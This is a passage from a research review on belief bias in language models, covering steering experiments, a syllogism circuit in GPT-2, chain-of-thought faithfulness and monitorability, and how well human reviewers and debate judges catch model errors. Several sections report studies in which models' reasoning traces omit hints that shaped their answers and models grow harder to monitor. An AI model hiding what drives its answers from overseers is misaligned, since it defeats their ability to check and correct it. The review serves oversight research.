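If the overlap matters, models with more of it should be more biased. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this with a regression on 57 combinations of model and prompt, allowing for differences between models and for whether the prompt asked for a chain of thought. An increase of 0.1 in similarity predicted an increase of about 0.056 in CE, the content-effect score (coefficient 0.557, p = .017). The 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.10 per 0.1 increase in similarity, so the relationship could be weak or quite strong. The 57 points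 also come from only ten models in three families, and the sorting problem described above could account for part of the relationship.

Steering gives more direct evidence, because researchers can often read a concept from a model's activations without being able to change its answers. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that researchers could detect the concept of the realization effect in a Gemma model's activations, but steering with it failed. The realization effect is people's tendency to take less risk after a settled loss than after a loss on paper.

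Bertolazzi and colleagues found that steering a model with the "plausible" direction while it judged arguments reversed most of its validity judgements at some late layers. Steering with the "valid" direction likewise reversed judgements of truth. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where this cross-task steering changed more than 75% of answers, while the smallest Qwen3 model reached about 50%.

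So a signal for plausibility can make a model call an argument valid. It is less certain that this happens in ordinary use, because the artificial signal comes from a different task and may be larger than the one a believable conclusion normally produces. The study also covers only syllogisms built from ten sets of terms, models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and one token position. It treats plausibility as yes-or-no, although people find some false statements much harder to believe than others.

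### A reasoning circuit and its interference

These experiments do not show which parts of a model make belief affect its answer. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for the parts responsible for a simple inference in GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 OpenAI model with 345 million parameters. The model had to complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The right answer is C, and an easy mistake is B, which repeats the first premise.

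The researchers changed the second B to an unrelated letter, which breaks the argument. They then copied activations from the intact version into the broken one to see which attention heads restored the preference for C. (Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text.) They describe four stages:

1. Early heads repeat the first premise, which favours B.
2. Other heads detect that B occurs in both premises.
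3. A head in the eleventh layer suppresses B.
4. Later heads carry C to the end of the text, where the model gives its answer.

This is closer to correcting a bad first guess than to applying a rule of logic. With letters, the circuit was both necessary and sufficient. The model did worse when the researchers disabled the circuit's heads, and did as well as before when they disabled all the others.

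When the premises used words, belief interfered. The circuit was still necessary, and it recovered much of the model's performance by itself on premises such as "All men are humans" and "All humans are mortal". But it could not do so when a premise was false, as in "All pilots are people" and "All people are blond". Here the correct completion, that all pilots are blond, is false, and the wrong one, that all pilots are people, is true, so belief favours the mistake.

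In another test, Kim and colleagues changed only the subject, such as "pilots", which should not affect whether the answer is "people" or "blond". When the terms were letters, the change had an average effect of 0.00 on the model's preference, but when they were words, it lowered the preference for the right answer by 0.66. They conclude that attention heads carrying world knowledge contaminate a mechanism that is otherwise independent of content.

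The evidence for the mechanism is better than for what contaminates it. The fall of 0.66 had a standard deviation of 1.27, so the effect varied greatly between items. The test also does not identify heads that store particular beliefs. Knowledge does not always favour the believable answer. Two larger models with a similar circuit, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, did better on the false premises than on the true ones (51% against 40%, and 43% against 31%). The circuit was sufficient for only five of the 15 forms of syllogism that are valid in modern logic. All the arguments were valid, so the study does not explain why a model would accept the invalid argument about roses.

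### Correcting the bias from inside

If plausibility influences a model's judgements of validity, removing that influence should reduce the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues built a corrective vector by subtracting the average activation over all the plausibility problems from the average over all the validity problems. They multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at the layer where it worked best. The content effect (CE) of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 0.348 to 0.072, while its accuracy barely changed, from 81.62% to 82.21%.

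That small change in accuracy is the average of two large changes in opposite directions. The reported accuracy is the mean over the four types of item, so accuracy is half the CE above that mean where logic and belief agree and half the CE below it where they conflict.

| Qwen2.5-32B | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 99.0% | 64.2% |
| After | 85.8% | 78.6% |

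The correction caused nearly as many mistakes as it removed. If it had only cancelled the shift in the model's threshold and left d′ at 2.6, accuracy should have risen to about 90%. The correction seems to have also reduced the model's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments, or made the model favour one answer. A lower CE after such a correction is therefore not enough reason for an overseer to trust the model's judgements more.

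The reported result for Qwen3-14B is much better, with CE falling from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy rising from 86.54% to 96.70%. But the large gain in accuracy needs confirmation, because the paper's main results also give 96.70% for the same model with a chain of thought and no steering. An appendix gives 98.47% for that unsteered condition, which is more credible because its components match whole numbers of correct answers. One component of the main figure is 99.90%, which is impossible for a group of 102 problems, where a single mistake gives 99.02%. The steered accuracy could match the main figure by coincidence or through a copying error, and the paper doesn't give the results by type of item that would show which.

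Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, computed their vector differently, as the average activation on correct answers minus the average on wrong ones. Adding the same vector on every problem raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B from 58% to 74% and greatly reduced its content effect. Their formula for the content effect also counts differences between valid and invalid arguments, so its values can't be compared with CE. No strength of the vector helped two of the eight models tested without worked examples.

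Adding the vector generally improved accuracy on invalid arguments, and subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones. In signal detection terms, this looks like a change in the threshold for calling an argument valid. Valentino and colleagues therefore chose whether to add or subtract the vector separately for each problem. Their method, K-CAST, finds the training problems with the most similar activations and makes the choice based on whether most of them are valid. It raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 78% to 93%, but Qwen 2.5 3B's stayed at 85%.

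K-CAST uses the correct labels of its training problems to set the direction in which it steers the model's activations. The gain for Llama shows that its activations contained information about validity that was not used in its answers, but not that the model reasons better without the labels. The simpler method, with one fixed vector, transferred poorly to other reasoning tasks. In six tests on two other benchmarks, accuracy rose in two, stayed the same in one and fell in three, including a drop from 62% to 52% for Gemma 2 9B.

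Maraia and colleagues report the largest gains. For each syllogism, they wrote a version with letters in place of the content words. They trained small networks, called Abstractors, to take the model's activation on the original and predict a suitable activation for an abstract argument. During a second pass through the problem, they blended this prediction into the model's own activations. Their main measure is bias-penalised accuracy:

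BPA = accuracy × (1 − |accuracy where logic and belief agree − accuracy where they conflict|)

A model with 90% accuracy and a 20-point gap scores 90 × 0.8 = 72. On English syllogisms, the Abstractors raised average BPA across six models from 58.1 to 97.0. Although they were trained only on English, they also raised the average from 47.8 to 85.6 in six other widely used languages, including Chinese, and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

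The steered models' accuracy on English was 4% to 17% higher, in relative terms, than the same models' accuracy on the letter versions. Removing content alone should not produce that advantage, so the result may not show that models reason well once content is removed. The Abstractors learned from abstract examples that the model had answered correctly, with the valid and invalid ones kept apart, so they may also have supplied information about the right answer. Ordinary fine-tuning reached an average of 95.9, nearly as high, without trying to separate logic from content.

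At the strengths Maraia and colleagues chose, steering also made the models up to about 5% worse at predicting ordinary text by a standard measure, and it hurt their performance on factual questions more than on reasoning questions. An overseer could turn steering on only for logic problems to limit this harm. But steering requires access to a model's activations, so someone who can use a model only through a company's interface cannot steer it.

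### Comparison with two-process theories

Psychologists have often explained belief bias with two kinds of thinking. A fast, intuitive process (System 1) responds to whether the conclusion is believable, and a slower, deliberate one (System 2) can work out whether it follows. On this view, people make errors that match their beliefs when they don't use the slow process or when it fails to override the fast one. Evans and Curtis-Holmes reported in 2005 that people show more belief bias when they have to answer quickly, which fits the theory.

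The circuit study's findings partly resemble this account. One mechanism in GPT-2 Medium works with any content, other parts of the model respond to particular words, and the answer depends on both. The mechanism also suppresses an initial response, but that response comes from repeating a premise, so this suppression is not a check on belief.

The models show no sign of separate fast and slow reasoning processes. When a model must answer in one word, every answer passes through the same number of layers, and Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the directions for "valid" and "plausible" become effective at similar depths. They cite brain-imaging studies that link the two kinds of human reasoning to different brain areas, whereas the models' directions for the two judgements overlap. Overlapping directions do not rule out separate components, however, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest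 that some exist.

Lampinen and colleagues argue that a single network can give both biased and logical answers, depending on the context. On a simpler task, completing inferences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then", a few worked examples changed Chinchilla's answers from strongly biased to nearly perfect. They suggest that the network may have learned to choose between an intuitive answer and a logical one without a separate system for logic. In people, they note, the control needed to override a habitual response is thought to depend mainly on frontal brain regions outside the language areas. The closest thing a model has to slow deliberation is the reasoning it writes before it answers.

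## Whether written reasoning reveals an error driven by belief

Overseers may read a model's chain of thought to check whether the model is planning something it shouldn't do, or to check whether its answer is right. Belief bias affects these two checks very differently.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring reasoning traces for "the intent to misbehave", although they expect some misbehaviour to go unnoticed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading traces can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitoring more broadly, to include detecting mistakes.

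A model that accepts the rose argument because its conclusion, that roses are flowers, is true has no intent to mislead, so a monitor that checks the reasoning trace for bad intentions will correctly find none. The error does little harm to this use of traces unless someone takes the clean result to mean that the answer is correct.

A model may not be able to hide a plot as easily as it hides the effect of belief. A plot may take many steps, which the model may have to write down to work out. Belief can bias an answer without any written steps, and Qwen2.5-32B was most biased when it answered in one word.

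For someone checking the answer, the harm depends on what the model writes.

### Three traces for the rose argument

Suppose a model wrongly accepts this argument as valid: "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers." The table shows three invented reasoning traces that could lead to this answer.

| Trace | What a reader could detect |
|---|---|
| "All flowers need water, so whatever needs water is a flower. Roses need water, so they are flowers. The argument is valid." | An invalid step. The premise does not imply that everything that needs water is a flower. |
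| "The first premise connects flowers with water, and the second shows that roses share this need. The premises therefore support the conclusion. The argument is valid." | A gap. No sentence is plainly false, but nothing explains how needing water makes something a flower. |
| "All flowers need water, but so do other things. Roses could be one of those, so the premises don't prove that they are flowers. The argument is valid." | A contradiction between the reasoning and the answer, which a reader can notice without knowing any logic. |

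A careful reader could find a fault in each of the three traces but could not tell from any of them that belief was the cause. People also take "all A are B" to mean "all B are A" when the terms are just letters, so the invalid step may not come from beliefs about roses. The contradiction could be a slip in writing the answer, like Bard's on the card task about postage.

A trace can also expose belief-driven reasoning behind a correct answer. If a model rejects the dolphin argument "because dolphins are not flowers", its answer is right but its reason is bad. Someone who reads the trace can see that the model may accept the rose argument, which checking only the answer would not reveal.

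### What writing out the reasoning does to the bias

Chain of thought greatly reduced belief bias in the tests by Bertolazzi and colleagues. The content-effect score fell in nine of the ten models, and the average fell from 0.23 to 0.05. For example, the score fell from 0.348 to 0.096 for Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 for Qwen3-14B (0.017 in the paper's appendix). The exception, Qwen3-32B, had little bias to begin with and stayed at 0.06.

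CE also falls when only a model's logic improves, so the signal detection calculation from the first section is useful again. The figures below are calculated from the published percentages for Qwen2.5-32B, with the same correction for item types on which the model made no errors.

| Qwen2.5-32B | One-word answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.6% | 94.6% |
| Sensitivity, d′ (average for plausible and implausible conclusions) | 2.6 | 3.7 |
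| Shift in the criterion, c, between plausible and implausible conclusions | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Errors on 384 problems | 75 | 23 |
| Belief-consistent errors | 73 | 22 |

The higher sensitivity alone would have reduced CE to about 0.18. The rest of the fall came from a smaller shift in the criterion, so writing out the reasoning seems to have improved the model's logic and reduced its bias toward plausible conclusions.

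Almost all the remaining errors were still belief-consistent. An overseer would therefore see far fewer mistakes from this model, but nearly every one would agree with common sense. However, only about half of the remaining errors by Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, were belief-consistent (12 of 23).

Chain of thought did not significantly change the similarity between the models' internal directions for "valid" and "plausible" (p = .625), though with only ten models, the test could have missed a modest change. But plots of Qwen2.5-32B's activations showed fewer borderline cases when the model had written out its reasoning. With fewer borderline cases, a shift in the threshold changes fewer answers. This may explain how the bias could shrink while the directions stayed similar, but nobody has tested it.

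Models do not always write out their reasoning when asked. Under two of the three prompts that requested it, Qwen2.5-7B mostly answered directly. Its CE averaged about 0.27 on those two prompts, compared with 0.15 on the one that did elicit reasoning. Poddar and colleagues told models to think step by step but also to respond with exactly one word, so their experiment provides little evidence about the effect of written reasoning.

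The benefit may also apply only to problems that a model can solve in steps, since Kraishan found that longer reasoning did not reliably reduce models' decision biases.

### Why a second study found less benefit

Chain of thought helped less in the experiment by Maraia and colleagues than in the one by Bertolazzi and colleagues. In the Maraia experiment, it raised average bias-penalised accuracy (accuracy reduced in proportion to the content effect) on English syllogisms from 58.1 to 72.0. The same formula gives a rise from about 64 to 90 for Bertolazzi and colleagues' ten models.

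The 72.0 is the average of the English results for six models in the paper's table, but according to the text, the team ran chain of thought on only three models to save computing. For those three, the English average rose from 44.3 to 61.9. They also improved by about 11 points in six other widely used languages, and by 3 points in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

The choice of models explains much of the difference between the studies. Mistral-7B, which Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test, scored only 30.2 without chain of thought and 34.3 with it. The results are closer for the three models that both studies tested.

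| Bias-penalised accuracy | Bertolazzi and colleagues: direct | With chain of thought | Maraia and colleagues: direct | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 76.5 | 50.8 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 68.1 | 96.8 | 72.3 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75.5 | 94.1 | 79.4 | 86.8 |
| Average | 62.5 | 89.1 | 67.5 | 83.9 |

On these models, the two studies' chain-of-thought results differ by about 5 points instead of 18. Qwen2.5-7B gained roughly as much in both studies, so most of the remaining difference comes from the other two models.

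The prompts probably account for some of the difference. Maraia and colleagues told models to conclude within a few sentences, stopped them after 512 tokens, and used a program to search the text for a verdict. Qwen3-14B is a reasoning model, so the limit may have cut off some of its traces before the answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues also asked Qwen3-14B to keep its thinking concise, but they required the final answer in a fixed format. The two studies also used different sets of syllogisms.

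Another difference is that Maraia and colleagues' prompt told models to ignore whether the statements were plausible. This should have reduced belief bias, but the models still showed it.

One of their printed traces shows how a belief can enter written reasoning. The premises were that all cows are mammals and some mammals are not birds, and the conclusion was that no birds are cows. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. The model called the argument valid "because a bird is not a mammal". That statement is also true, and adding it as a premise would make the argument valid, but it was not one of the premises given.

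The model's statements about animals in that trace are true, so a reader will find the fault only by asking where each statement came from. Maraia and colleagues report that traces of this general kind, which justify a believable answer, appeared consistently when logic and belief conflicted, but do not give a count.

### Traces that defend the first answer

In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) examined how a model's prior beliefs affect its written reasoning. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, social situations and algebra, but not on syllogisms.

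They first measured how likely the model was to give each answer without reasoning, and took these probabilities as its prior belief. A belief was strong if most of the probability was on one answer. The model then wrote a chain of thought and answered again. They treated this as two stages:

P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

Belief could influence the reasoning (R) that the model writes in response to the question (Q), the answer (A) it draws from that reasoning, or both. To separate the two stages, the researchers had four stronger models read each reasoning trace and vote on which answer it supported.

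The main analysis covers Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. When the model's prior belief was strong, its written reasoning was shorter and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the other options. The reasoning was also more likely to support the answer the model would have given without it. When the model was confident in a wrong answer at the start, its final answer was usually wrong too.

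When the model was more confident in a wrong answer, more of its errors came from the reasoning it wrote. Its ability to follow that reasoning to an answer changed much less. A reader who checked only whether the answer followed from the trace would therefore often find that it did, as in the fluent trace about roses.

Chain of thought helped most on algebra, where it raised OLMo2-7B's accuracy from 24% to 53%. On CommonsenseQA, it lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 71% to 69%. Wan and colleagues think prior belief matters less in mathematics because the problems have formal rules.

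These findings are correlational and may have another explanation. A model that has learned something false will use it both when it answers directly and when it writes out its reasoning, even if it weighs the evidence fairly. Everyday questions also require prior knowledge, so relying on it is not a mistake in the way it is on a syllogism. Still, the study suggests that a model can write its reasoning to fit an answer it was already likely to give.

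### Whether traces mention what influenced the answer

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reports what actually produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for steps that matter to the answer, an answer that depends on those steps, and no missing critical causes. They consider sound reasoning ideal but do not strictly require it, because a model may faithfully report bad reasoning. The trace with the invalid step could therefore be faithful. If belief produced the fluent trace, it leaves out a critical cause.

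Most tests of faithfulness use planted hints. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

In an early version of this test in 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the options so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and their written reasoning justified the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

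In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint added. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. The reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer trace is not necessarily more complete.

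Young used the same six kinds of hint to test 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each kind. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The share of traces that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this share better than model size did.

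How often models mentioned a hint also depended on the type of hint and on where the researcher looked. Models mentioned a user's suggested answer 53.9% of the time, but hints in the "consistency" category only 35.5% of the time. A keyword search found mentions in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of the text that accompanied their answers. A reviewer who sees only that text would therefore miss most of the mentions.

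These rates are inexact because they depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Barez and colleagues cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

None of these studies tested prior belief as the hidden influence. Researchers can remove a hint to see whether the answer changes, but they cannot remove a model's knowledge that roses are flowers. Wan and colleagues measured prior belief but did not check whether the traces mentioned its influence. Bertolazzi and colleagues and Maraia and colleagues varied the believability of conclusions but did not count how often the traces mentioned believability. Syllogisms would allow such a count, because replacing roses with dolphins changes the belief without changing the logical form.

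Models might mention belief less often than they mention a planted hint. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A true fact about roses may act more like a helpful hint than a harmful one. But a model told to ignore plausibility might comment on it often, and only a direct test can show which happens.

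### When the written steps shape the answer

A model may write sensible steps that have little effect on its answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by planting errors in traces:

1. They took a question that the model had answered correctly in several steps.
2. They changed one step, for example by altering a number or ruling out the correct option.
3. They deleted everything after that step and made the model continue.

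If the model still reached the correct answer, it had either ignored the error or corrected it. If it reached a wrong answer, the error had probably carried through to that answer. The main results are for Gemma-2-9B.

| Type of question | Accuracy before the change | Wrong answers after the change |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

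The mathematics problems had altered numbers and the others had altered text, but the difficulty of the task mattered much more than the kind of error. The share of wrong answers was 64.5% when Jia and Mu altered numbers in harder arithmetic problems, but only 6.5% when they altered the text of the school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, while a small reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output followed the errors less often.

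The rose argument is easy for the best current models, so their traces may have little to do with their answers to it. A trace probably matters more on a difficult legal or scientific argument, where a mistaken step is more likely to affect the answer, so the steps are more worth checking. Jia and Mu worry that errors on hard problems will spread before a monitor can intervene, but a reviewer can still stop them by reading the trace before anyone acts on the answer.

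The experiment is limited evidence about belief-driven errors for two reasons. A model that ignored the changed step could still have relied on the unchanged steps before it, so its written reasoning may still have affected its answer. The planted errors also contradicted what the model would otherwise have concluded, and a model might be less likely to correct a belief-consistent error.

### Reasoning without written steps

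Models are increasingly able to solve problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models solve more problems without a chain of thought as their base models get better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. The researchers conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, though they describe their measures as imperfect proxies. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

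For belief bias, this trend has two opposite effects. A more capable model makes fewer errors on simple arguments. But if it can judge an argument before it writes out its reasoning, the trace may omit the step that decided the answer, and a larger share of the remaining errors may come with fluent traces like the one about roses.

Training might make traces more useful. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for traces that carried more information about their outputs. This made traces easier to monitor in three models whose traces had deteriorated, and it made traces and outputs more consistent. Such training should reduce contradictions like the one in the third rose trace, but it may do nothing about the fluent trace, because that trace already predicts the answer "valid".

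### What a reader can conclude from a trace

A defender of traces could reasonably reply that none of this matters much for checking answers, because a bad step is on the page, where anyone can find it, whatever caused the model to write it. Belief bias differs from deception in this respect. An overseer who wants to know a model's intentions needs the trace to be faithful, but one who wants to know whether an argument is valid does not. If every step follows from the premises, the conclusion does too, just as a correct proof remains correct when a student has copied it.

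The reply works best when the model writes out the invalid step in full. The fluent trace leaves a step out, so the reader has no invalid step to find. A reader could reject every trace with a gap, but that would also reject many correct answers, because people and models leave obvious steps out of good arguments too. A reader who checked facts instead of inferences would accept the cow trace. The next section covers how often people make that mistake.

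A bad step makes the written argument fail, but the answer may still be right. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, to find the perimeter without mentioning the correction.

The hint studies suggest that a reader may be able to infer little from a trace that does not mention belief. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 50% chance that belief drove an answer, and that models never mention belief when it played no part. If a model mentioned belief as often as DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale mentioned Young's hints, a trace that did not mention it would lower that probability to about 9%. At Seed-1.6-Flash's rate, the probability would fall only to about 38%. Nobody has measured the rate for belief, so a reviewer does not know which figure is closer.

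## When reviewers miss the same errors as the model

A bad step in a trace does little harm if the reviewer notices it. How many errors get through depends on how often the model errs and how often the reviewer misses those particular errors:

uncaught-error rate = model's error rate × reviewer's miss rate on the model's errors

A reviewer's overall miss rate can be misleading. Someone who catches nine out of ten errors may still miss most of a particular model's errors if that model mostly makes the kind they overlook.

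For example, when answering in one word, Qwen2.5-32B accepted 32.5% of invalid arguments with plausible conclusions and 2% of those with implausible ones. Suppose its reviewers are as easily misled as the students in 1983 experiments by Evans and colleagues, who accepted 71% of the first kind and 10% of the second.

| Invalid arguments | Model accepts | Reviewer accepts | Both accept | Model's errors that review removes |
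|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible conclusion | 32.5% | 71% | 23% | 29% |
| Implausible conclusion | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 90% |

If the two kinds of argument are equally common, these reviewers accept about 40% of all invalid arguments but 68% of those the model accepts, because nearly all the model's errors have plausible conclusions. Almost 12% of invalid arguments therefore get past both the model and the reviewers, compared with the 7% predicted by multiplying their overall acceptance rates.

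The students judged only a few forms of syllogism and did not see a model's verdict or reasoning, so real reviewers could do better or worse. The uncaught-error rate would also vary across the three experiments, from 21% with the lowest acceptance rate for plausible conclusions (66%) to 30% with the highest (92%).

### Errors on the same arguments

The calculation treats all invalid arguments with plausible conclusions as equally tempting. If the same ones are especially tempting to both the model and the reviewer, the reviewer will miss more of the model's errors than calculated.

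Suppose that half of these arguments are hard and half are easy. The model accepts 55% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones, while reviewers accept 92% and 50%. The averages are still 32.5% and 71%, but the uncaught-error rate is now

½ × (0.55 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.50) = 0.278

About 28% of the arguments get past both the model and the reviewers, up from 23%, and review removes only one in seven of the model's errors. The uncaught-error rate is the product of the two average acceptance rates plus their covariance, which measures how much the rates rise and fall together across arguments. With these averages, the uncaught-error rate could range from 3.5%, if the model erred mainly on arguments that reviewers get right, to 32.5%, if reviewers missed every error.

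Lampinen and colleagues found a correlation between human and model accuracy on individual syllogisms, which suggests that the covariance is positive. Whether belief or logical form caused the correlation doesn't matter for oversight, because the overseer misses the error either way.

### The evidence for a shared blind spot

A limited search found no experiment in which people reviewed a language model's arguments and some of those arguments had believable but invalid conclusions. The case that reviewers share the model's blind spot therefore combines separate findings:

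- Many models, though not the best recent ones, accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable.
- People do the same, but the evidence comes from people who were solving problems, not checking someone else's answers.
- People and models find some of the same arguments hard. This rests mainly on five older models.
- People lean towards an AI system's answer when they check it. The experiments on this used questions about law, medicine and science instead of syllogisms.

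Even if each of these is true, the combination may not be. A reviewer whose job is to find faults may be more suspicious than a student taking a test, or may check less carefully because the model is usually right.

### People checking a model's answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied reviewers who knew that a model was right most of the time but not always. They gave 192 people four questions each, with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

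Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always copying the model's original answer. Their final answers were wrong on 120 of the 192 questions the model got wrong (62.5%). Their overall score implies they were also wrong on about 100 of the 576 questions it got right.

Even the 72 successes overstate how well people scrutinised the model. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or did both. Probing of this kind therefore succeeded for only about a fifth of the model's 192 errors.

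Talking to the model roughly doubled the odds that participants gave its original answer when that answer was wrong, and raised them about 4.5 times when it was right. So participants distinguished between good and bad answers, but they moved towards both. In a second study, participants researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

Participants' skill at logic, measured by a separate syllogism test, correlated only weakly (0.15) with their accuracy on the main task, though that task depended heavily on specialist knowledge. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and a model together had done better than either alone. They concluded that people had probably helped by knowing things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

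However, people and models do not always fall for the same arguments. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Each person rated 32 comments, half of which contained a fallacy. People gave relatively high ratings to hasty generalisations, which draw a broad conclusion from too few cases. The models gave relatively high ratings to appeals to nature and tradition, such as the claim that people should keep fearing snakes because they always have. A human reviewer has a better chance of catching a model's mistake when their weaknesses differ like this.

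The experiment also varied who had supposedly written the comments. People gave fallacious comments an average of 3.35 when the label named a human author, 2.53 when it named an AI and 2.40 when there was no label. Knowing that a text came from an AI system therefore did little to make people less critical of it. The participants Recchia and colleagues observed may have deferred to the model because they lacked expertise, or because they knew it was usually right. But Nahar and colleagues did not measure whether participants agreed with the comments' conclusions, so we cannot tell from their results how much belief contributed.

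### People reading a model's reasoning

A reviewer who has the trace can check each step, but may not be able to tell which steps mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on school mathematics problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as having influenced it. They then gave 80 people 50 questions, each asking which of four candidate sentences had influenced a later one.

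People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Taking longer did not help, nor did a background in science or familiarity with AI reasoning. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only 40% of the time. People did better on traces from DeepSeek-R1 (38% correct) than on those from Qwen3 (21%).

The test may exaggerate how badly people misread traces. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer for which earlier sentence this depends on is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model started planning its next step instead. A reader might choose the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but deleting that sentence changed nothing because the model could still read the distance in the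 original problem. A deletion that changes the next sentence may also leave the final answer unchanged.

Levy and colleagues tested whether people can trace an influence, but they didn't test whether people can spot an invalid step. Their result gives reason to doubt reviewers who claim to know why the model accepted an argument.

### Judges who already hold a belief

Research on debate gives the closest evidence of what happens when a reviewer already believes the model's wrong answer. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong about half the time.

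Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds with GPT-4o acting either as a single adviser or as debaters. Each format had 448 sessions. The table shows the results for the single adviser.

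| Judge's first answer | Adviser's answer | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

The last row is the closest match to a shared blind spot. When the judge and the adviser started with the same wrong answer, the judge kept it in 81% of sessions. The figure was 91% among people with mainstream views, but that is based on 43 sessions. About half the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when the adviser was wrong, so a wrong adviser could also create a shared error.

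Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges with mainstream views, the published figures imply that debate corrected 43% of wrong first answers and consultancy 42%, so debate was practically no better at removing false beliefs. It did better with these judges mainly because it overturned only 13% of right first answers, compared with 36% for consultancy. Among sceptical judges, debate's advantage over consultancy was not statistically significant.

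A consultant that is wrong half the time is also much less reliable than most current models, so the table is more useful for seeing what happens after an error than for estimating how often review fails overall.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test with 507 people across five experiments. Each person judged one question, drawn from ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the subject, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

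People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate was statistically significant, but that group had started 10 points lower. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and at those sizes the 9-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance. The study is better evidence that debate helps people revise their answers than that it beats a single adviser.

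After debate, more confident judgements were somewhat more likely to be correct. In the two debate conditions that Carro and colleagues combined, 61% of all judgements were correct, compared with 74% of those made with at least 75% confidence.

### AI reviewers

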